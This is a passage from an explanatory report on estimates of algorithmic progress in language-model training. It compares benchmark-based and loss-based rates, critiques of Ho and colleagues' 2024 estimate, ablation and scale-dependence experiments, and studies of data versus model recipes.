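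Density matters most for the cost of running a model, and several newer estimates measure that cost directly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Prices also fall because of cheaper hardware and changes in developers' profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), which uses only open models and removes hardware gains. Neither figure is a rate for training compute, since a developer can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer.

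### Overall judgements

Some researchers have given an overall judgement instead of a statistical estimate. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put algorithmic progress over the previous two years at about 4.5× a year, and was open to much higher figures. Greenblatt made the estimate by eye, comparing the gains from additional compute with those that seemed to come from better methods. It covers useful tasks such as autonomous software engineering and includes post-training. It excludes data that companies buy or pay large numbers of people to create, which benchmark-based estimates count as progress. Also in 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

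Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in 2026 and found that their ranges together span about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The review's best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. Its author thinks the evidence is poor but doubts that several methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU also implies 2 to 5 times a year.

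The same review gives a reason to doubt its guess of a 10-fold gain per year. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different. Better data could account for much of that gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small controlled experiments in which data contributed more than model design, but the gains between 2019 and 2025 were only 12-fold and 3.7-fold, respectively.

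The table lists the main estimates. Their ranges are not directly comparable because some are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and others show the spread between model families or capability levels.

| Source | Yearly factor (range) | Quantity measured | Period and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 (1–50) | Efficiency of the most capable models | Record-setting models up to 2025, without distilled ones |
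| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, highest b | 9 (3–40) | Efficiency of the most efficient models | Models up to 2025, without distilled ones |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | 20 (7–40) | Average efficiency | Models with compute estimates, up to 2025 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 (2–400) | Catch-up | Ten capability ranges, up to 2025 |
| Scher, median | 16 | Catch-up | Twelve thresholds, March 2023 to September 2025 |
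| Scher, weighted average | 57 | Catch-up | Nine thresholds, March 2023 to September 2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | Efficiency gains shared by all developers | 809 non-reasoning models, October 2022 to March 2025 |
| Greenblatt | 4.5 | Overall efficiency on useful tasks, by judgement | About 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | Overall efficiency including post-training, by judgement | Review of published estimates, 2026 |
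| Xiao and colleagues | 12 | Parameters needed for a given score | 29 open base models released since 2023 |
| Roodman | 13 | Price of a given level of performance | Five benchmarks, since 2023 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | Price of open models, with hardware gains removed | GPQA Diamond, estimate from 2025 |

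## Loss-based estimates and why they differ from benchmark-based ones

Much of the debate over these yearly rates starts from an older, lower estimate of about 3× a year, which Ho and colleagues derived in 2024 from the pretraining loss of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Scher calls their paper the canonical one on algorithmic progress.

### The 2024 estimate

Researchers can test almost any language model on how well it predicts a given text, whereas no benchmark of skills has stayed useful from 2012 to the present. Ho and colleagues chose three test sets on which papers had reported results for many years. Two, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text. The third, Penn Treebank, is an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The researchers gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests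 of 25 models. Only 231 had the details needed for the analysis, such as parameter count and amount of training data. The main fit uses at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers with many similar models don't dominate it.

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

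N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor that no model can get below. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that increase exponentially with time:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × t)

effective data = D × e^(h × t)

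Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of progress. If h is positive, a newer model needs less data than an older one to learn the same amount. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g + h) a year with physical compute held fixed. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

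They compared about 90 versions of this model by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gives each test set its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It has no floor, because the data were too noisy to locate one. Its predictions explain about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

The rate can be calculated from the published coefficients. Better methods shrink the data term by about 3.8% a year, and the term's exponent, β, is 0.030. With an exponent this small, ten times as much data would shrink the term by only 7%, so a 3.8% reduction is equivalent to a large increase in data. Dividing 0.038 by 0.030 gives the growth rate of effective data, h = 1.27. The corresponding rate for parameters, g, is −0.01, or practically zero. The two rates sum to about 1.25, so effective compute grows 3.5-fold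 a year and the compute requirement halves every 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the median halving time was 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3.

The split between parameters and data is much less reliable than the total. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters.

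The figure of 3× a year comes from pooling the different versions of the model, which gives a median halving time of 7.5 months, or 1.6 halvings a year (2^1.6 is about 3). The 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, or yearly factors from about 130 down to 1.4. The upper end of the yearly factor usually appears as 64, which corresponds to a halving time of 2 months. Ho and colleagues themselves doubt the fastest rates in this range.

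In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues reported a preferred estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Before publication, they corrected errors in the data and pooled a more varied set of models. The pooled median barely changed, but its 95% interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

The result also depends on how repeated training data is counted. Some papers in the dataset report training on the same text 100 to 1,000 times. If D counts every repetition as new data, the median halving time falls from 6.1 to 3.0 months. If the analyst also assumes a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number of passes, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero progress. Ho and colleagues had good reason to count each text once, since each additional pass improves a model less, but a robust result would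 vary less with this choice.

### How much of the gain came from compute

A halving time of 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute therefore accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute and better methods for 42%.

Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold estimate, which depends on extending the trend over nine years. No comparison between models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and such a comparison would be hard to find because nobody in 2014 trained a model with close to the compute used in 2023.

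They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide up the fall in loss itself. The method adds the changes between two models in every possible order and averages what each change contributes. Changes in how efficiently models used their parameters contributed almost nothing. The table shows some of the results, and its rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | Larger model | More data | Better use of data |
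|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Summarizing all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the fall in loss to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is mostly below 42% because this method divides the fall in loss rather than the growth in effective compute. In the preferred fit, nearly all algorithmic progress acts through the data term, where even a large gain in effective data lowers the loss only slightly.

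Developers were increasing their compute faster in the years covered by later comparisons, so the falling share of algorithms does not necessarily mean that innovation slowed. A test for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress showed, if anything, a slight acceleration. The largest single advance was the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about two years of average algorithmic progress.

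### Criticism and re-estimates

The model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this could bias the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods use more data, the fit underestimates progress, as a pooled fit to benchmark scores would. If they use less data because they feel less need for it, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

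Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the estimate is too high, but doesn't claim to know the direction of the bias. In experiments that kept the methods fixed, the data exponent β was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. With the larger exponent, the same yearly reduction in loss would be equivalent to a much smaller increase in data. The logarithmic growth rate would be about nine times lower, so progress of 3× a year would become about 1.13×. Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

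A ninefold correction is probably too large, because the experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while the preferred fit has no floor and its exponent applies to the whole loss. Under the scaling law quoted earlier, loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, a 1% increase in compute at 10²⁰ operations lowers the total loss by about 0.05%. Ho and colleagues' fit gives nearly the same figure. Most of their models were trained with between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, a range where they found that the competing laws have similar slopes. But this agreement concerns compute as a whole, so it doesn't make the exponent for data more reliable, and that exponent accounts for nearly all of the estimated progress.

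Other checks also suggest a rate below 3× a year. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues skipped the statistical model and looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. These are improvements of about 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scale, they could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, and they attribute most of the rest to methods that help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from their results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose historically, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸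 operations.

Not every re-estimate is lower. Epoch AI lists a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and two colleagues that also arrived at 3× a year (95% interval 2× to 40×), though that figure includes some gains from post-training. Whitfill also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it made little difference.

### One change, two multipliers

Loss and benchmark scores can give different compute multipliers for the same model even when both measurements are exact. In the invented example below, a developer replaces an old recipe with one that has a better mix of training data and much more post-training. The old recipe follows the scaling law quoted above, and its scores follow the invented benchmark from earlier, with a midpoint of 10²⁴ operations. The example uses the base model's loss and the finished model's score.

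| Recipe | Training compute | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 63% |
| Old | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.883 | 71% |
| Old | 10²⁵ | 1.843 | 86% |
| New | 10²⁴ | 1.883 | 86% |

The old recipe would need twice the compute to match the new model's loss and ten times the compute to match its benchmark score. The multiplier is therefore 2 when estimated from loss and 10 when estimated from the benchmark.

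The twofold gain measures how much compute the new recipe saves in learning to predict this text, while the tenfold gain measures how much more compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new model's test score. An old-recipe model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match that score and predict text better, so it might be stronger at tasks that neither the test nor the new post-training covers.

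### Testing the explanations

Post-training is the best-supported reason for the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based rates. It raises scores without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

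*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates the size of this effect using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well each model's base model predicted recent text (its loss), then used a linear formula to predict the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the finished model's release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress did not show up in the loss.

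At 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, 6.9 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4 to 6 a year. Multiplying that by the loss-based rate of 3 gives 13 to 18, well within the range of the benchmark-based estimates. The calculation is rough because it combines a rate from 2012–2023 with one from 2025–2026, and the slope comes from Llama models that are much weaker than those Ivanov tested. The 6.9 points also include any gain from longer reasoning when answering. Still, the calculation shows that changes after pretraining are large enough to account for most of the gap.

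The estimates also cover different periods. This difference overlaps with the one in post-training, because reasoning models appeared only after Ho and colleagues' data end. Loss-based methods don't inherently give lower rates, because they don't do so for the years before reasoning models. The break that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in April 2024 implies a rate of about 2 before then and about 13 afterwards. Mertens and colleagues, who left out reasoning models, got 3.5. Loss-based estimates from newer models might also be higher than 3, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

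The effect of model size is harder to separate from the effect of the period studied. Most of the models in the loss data were trained with less than 10²² operations, while recent frontier models used thousands of times more. If new methods help large training runs most, estimates based on frontier models will be higher whether they use loss or benchmarks.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most improvements to model design in recent years have mattered far less than better data. But better data selection can improve benchmark scores more than it improves loss on a fixed text, or the reverse, because the loss improves with training data that resemble that text, while the scores improve with data that help answer the benchmark's questions.

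A training corpus can look excellent when judged by loss and poor when judged by benchmarks. One example is the Pile, a 2020 corpus that combines 22 sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and patents. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile had a perplexity of 5.59 on WikiText, compared with 8.27 for the same design trained on ordinary web text. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05, the web-text model would have needed about 60 times the compute to catch up. But when Patel and Han tested models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, those trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, a small corpus of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They suspect that code and patents do little to help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The two experiments compared the Pile with different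 web text, so they don't measure the same contrast.

For this reason, Patel and Han did not use loss on a fixed text to compare corpora. Their benchmark-based rate for model design and data together was 1.57× a year from 2019 to 2025, about half of Ho and colleagues' figure, so benchmark-based estimates aren't always higher. Patel and Han trained only small models, did no post-training and used data from public corpora, so their estimate leaves out much of what may have improved frontier models.

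The age of the test texts creates a similar problem. Many early models trained only on the training portion of WikiText or Penn Treebank, which closely resembles the test portion, while later ones trained on the wider web. This puts modern models at a disadvantage on the old texts at equal compute and could hide progress. About 13% of the models in the dataset had trained on the test text itself, which could give them an advantage. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 85% that had seen the training portion but not the test portion, the halving time was 5.7 months instead of 6.1, so this mismatch seems to have had little effect on the trend. Ivanov's results also barely changed between web text, code and other material, all of it newer than the models' training data.

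Tokenisers, which divide text into tokens, affect the loss more mechanically. If one tokeniser splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 200, two models that give the passage the same probability have the same total loss, but the model using 200 tokens has half the loss per token. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered one older network's perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the switch alone would look like more than three years of progress. The effect over the whole dataset was small. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 5.5 months. Ivanov adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokeniser.

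Training on material that resembles a benchmark raises benchmark-based estimates relative to loss-based ones. Fine-tuning experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that practice with multiple-choice questions can raise an MMLU score by several points, but such practice does little to help a model predict the text of a Wikipedia article. This effect probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of estimate, especially on single benchmarks. How much it adds to estimates based on a composite index is unknown.

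### Which measure to prefer

Pachocki makes the strongest claim for loss. He wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure because, he argues, the other methods used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has practical advantages over benchmarks. It changes smoothly, and a text does not become too easy the way a set of questions does. These properties let Ho and colleagues cover 11 years with three test sets.

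The case for benchmarks is that people use finished models to do things. Forethought says that nobody cares about pretraining loss for its own sake. When the 2024 paper came out, Ho said in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that the method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune models to perform. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

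Loss is the better measure for questions about pretraining, as long as the text stays the same and the analyst corrects for the tokeniser. It suits a developer deciding whether to adopt a new architecture. Someone estimating how soon a smaller developer could build a model with a given dangerous skill needs a benchmark for it, because post-training and distillation may provide much of that skill. For that question, an estimate of 3× a year is probably too low.

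Similar estimates can therefore measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving time with two other estimates that seem to confirm it, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year and an estimate of about 3× a year from the prices of open models. The halving time is based on pretraining loss, Amodei's guess is a judgement about overall efficiency, and the price-based estimate measures the cost of running a model. Ho's more recent best guess of 10× a year includes post-training, so it does not correct the 2024 result.

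## Controlled training experiments

Researchers who train their own models can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They also know exactly how much compute they used, and they can run an old method at sizes nobody tried when it was new. However, the largest runs in the two main studies used no more than 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

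### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues inferred from pretraining loss. They began with ablation experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

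| Newer component | What the component does | Older alternative | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Decides how to adjust each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
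| SwiGLU | Transforms values within a layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

These multipliers can't be multiplied together to get the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to their 2017 versions at once, the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. When they included the switch to the transformer from LSTMs, the leading language models before it, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They attribute the gap to components from the same period working well together, so that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in its original one.

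They then took estimates from other papers for three changes that are hard to test in tiny models: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenisers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a factor of about 76. On a logarithmic scale, that is 43% of the 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. All the models used the same tokeniser and the same source of web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The results fitted two power laws closely:

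LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer with 2017 components: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The constant 1.9 is the floor on the loss, and the remainder is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The transformer has a larger exponent, so its reducible loss falls faster as compute increases.

Suppose that an old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−a) and a new method's as C^(−b). To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a). Dividing that by C gives the compute multiplier, which is therefore proportional to

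C^(b/a − 1)

With exponents of 0.067 and 0.089, the power is 0.33, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage. The two fitted curves give these values:

| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12,000 |

The architecture is the same in every row. If a and b were equal, the power would be zero and the multiplier would be constant. This is the usual assumption, that progress shifts the curve sideways. If b were smaller than a, the new method's advantage would shrink as compute grew, and the new method would eventually do worse than the old one.

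This matters for yearly rates because developers have kept increasing their compute. If an industry switched from LSTMs to transformers, made no further algorithmic improvements, and raised its training compute 4.5-fold a year, its efficiency measured against LSTMs would still improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers. An analyst who uses an old reference method can therefore keep finding rapid progress after the methods have stopped improving.

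Assuming a constant shift introduces less error in some calculations than in others. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, so does a multiplier of this kind, which is why Fogelson and colleagues say that including it would not change their forecasting model's results. Including it does change the forecast if compute stops growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same issue for capability scores. Its main method assumes that better recipes raise b, the level of the line, but they could instead raise k, its slope, in which case developers with larger budgets would gain more capability.

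A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues' method has this problem. Their data include models trained with different amounts of compute at different dates, so the fit could in principle separate time from scale. But the same commenter noted that time and compute are strongly correlated in the data. The preferred fit also uses the same exponents for every year, so it cannot represent a curve that becomes steeper.

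The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the field found methods that favour large training runs because it was scaling up at the time. If compute stayed limited, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

### How much of the historical gain this explains

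Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit grows with scale. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that most additional compute should go to larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing parameters and training data at more similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming the Chinchilla law is true, rather than measuring it. The calculated gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² (their figure for a large training run in 2023), and more than 40-fold at 10²⁵.

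At 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers trained by the 2020 rule produced a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by the factor of 3.7, and the changes that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 81% of the 22,000-fold gain, up from 43%, and it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the explained part.

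The total is much less certain than the finding that the transformer's advantage grows. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and their largest LSTM about half that, so the total depends on extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that the strength of scale-dependence might itself vary with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The total's near match with the estimate from Ho and colleagues could easily be luck.

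Better tuning might also raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to scale LSTMs. Within the experiments, though, the transformer's advantage does grow, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to about 20-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ on the fitted curves.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) supports the general picture with cruder methods. The team trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Changes they expected to help at any scale gave a combined multiplier of up to 3.5. Changes they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and gave the larger ones no net gain or loss. They also estimate, from the translation results in the original transformer paper, that the transformer was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute compared with recurrent and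 convolutional networks.

Gundlach and colleagues may have been wrong to group mixture of experts with the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. They count it as a constant factor of no more than 2, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which its advantage keeps growing with compute. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. If either estimate is roughly right, the factor of 2.6 for changes that don't depend on scale is too low and includes one whose benefit grows with scale.

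Scale-dependence is a weaker explanation for recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its early-2026 review without much growth in training compute. That is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only as compute rises.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Millidge argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but relied on experience in the field, with little measurement. Patel and Han tested the idea directly in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, covering everything except the data, and one public training corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of web text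 filtered with a trained classifier.

They trained combinations of these at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, with the same tokeniser and context length throughout. At each budget they varied model size to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. They scored the models on the ten OLMES benchmarks, which are mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 corpus was 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 corpus, and the 2025 model recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe. The 2025 corpus needed only about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to match what the 2019 corpus achieved with 10¹⁹. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the combined gain came from data and one third from the model recipe.

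Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a good corpus mostly helped old and new recipes alike. Because they trained each pair only once, the other 12% includes noise as well as real interactions between recipe and corpus.

Even so, the compute multipliers overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han's direct comparison of the 2019 and 2025 pairs gives a combined rate of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As with the ablations, multiplying the separate compute savings overstates their joint effect, even when the gains in benchmark points add up.

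The result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so leave out the largest architectural gain. They also measure benchmark scores instead of loss. Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has said that their paper doesn't claim that data must account for the gap it leaves, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly. A commenter on the forum post *we run out of data in 2028-2031* similarly says that the paper is better evidence for algorithms that use large amounts of compute well than for data.

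Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model can also learn from poor text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that its developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, support this argument experimentally. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, given enough passes through the data. In the terms used above, the multiplier from filtering falls as compute grows and eventually drops below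 1.

Real training runs are still far from that point. Mohri and colleagues project that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would start to beat one well-known filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 10,000 times the compute of most 2026 Claude models. Looser filters may overtake strict ones at much lower compute, so the 12-fold gain from data probably shrinks at the frontier, but this evidence gives no reason to expect it to vanish.

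Patel and Han also think the experiment undervalues model improvements. In their view, these improvements mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can become too slow. Researchers developed sparse attention, better placement of normalization and more efficient low-level software largely to remove such limits. A test at 10¹⁹ operations captures little of this benefit because the old recipes mostly still work at that size, although Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one corpus. At 10²⁵ operations, training with an old recipe might fail, and then no finite multiplier would describe the improvement.

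### What ordinary improvements add up to

Leaving aside the transformer and the data, researchers still disagree about how much all the smaller changes to models and training are worth.

| Source | Changes included | Scale | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Four components, from 2017 to modern versions | About 10¹⁵ operations | 1.3 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Changes expected to help at any scale | Two sizes of small GPT-style model | Up to 3.5 |
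| Patel and Han | Published model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 10¹⁹ operations | 3.7 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, by judgement | Not specified | About 10 |
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | GPT-2-sized models in a speed contest, counted from 2019 to 2026 | 124 million parameters | About 30 |

The last figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on fixed data as quickly as possible. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this task improved about 1.6-fold a year. This is the highest figure in the table partly because the contestants optimize for a single target. The contest's founder has said that some of their tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. But Gundlach also thinks the figure shows that the ablation paper missed some innovations. The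 paper's results imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes puts the ordinary improvements at about 10-fold, up from 3- to 5-fold before readers pointed out omissions. That is roughly 30% a year, far below Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if engineers restore efficiency lost in moving to a larger cluster, an insider may call that algorithmic progress, but the growth of compute already includes the larger cluster. Readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018.

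As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from data. The division is plausible but weak support, because Byrnes chose the last three factors so that the product would equal 600.

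In the most detailed reply, a commenter argued that open data contradict such low figures. The commenter wrote that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40, and that one newer optimizer, Muon, accounts for about a factor of 2 by itself. One of the paper's authors answered that Muon and several of the other examples came after 2023, when the study period ends.

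The same commenter compared three model families on HellaSwag. DeepMind's Gopher models (2021) matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the benchmark, and Gopher even followed the less efficient 2020 scaling rule. The commenter took this as an example of a compute multiplier above 10 that no single published method explains.

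Byrnes replied that data could explain the gap. Gopher's training set held about 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 100 gigabytes in the Pile, which the other two families were trained on. The Pile's poor results in Patel and Han's later experiments make this explanation more likely. Gopher was also the older family, so its greater efficiency reflects a difference between developers and can't measure progress over time. DeepMind may well have had better unpublished methods too. Measuring their contribution would require training a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or with Pythia's recipe on DeepMind's books.

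## Reasoning models, post-training and inference compute

Data, architecture and tuning all affect how much a model gains from its pretraining compute. Since late 2024, developers have also raised scores with compute used after pretraining. A chart of scores against pretraining compute leaves out this additional compute.

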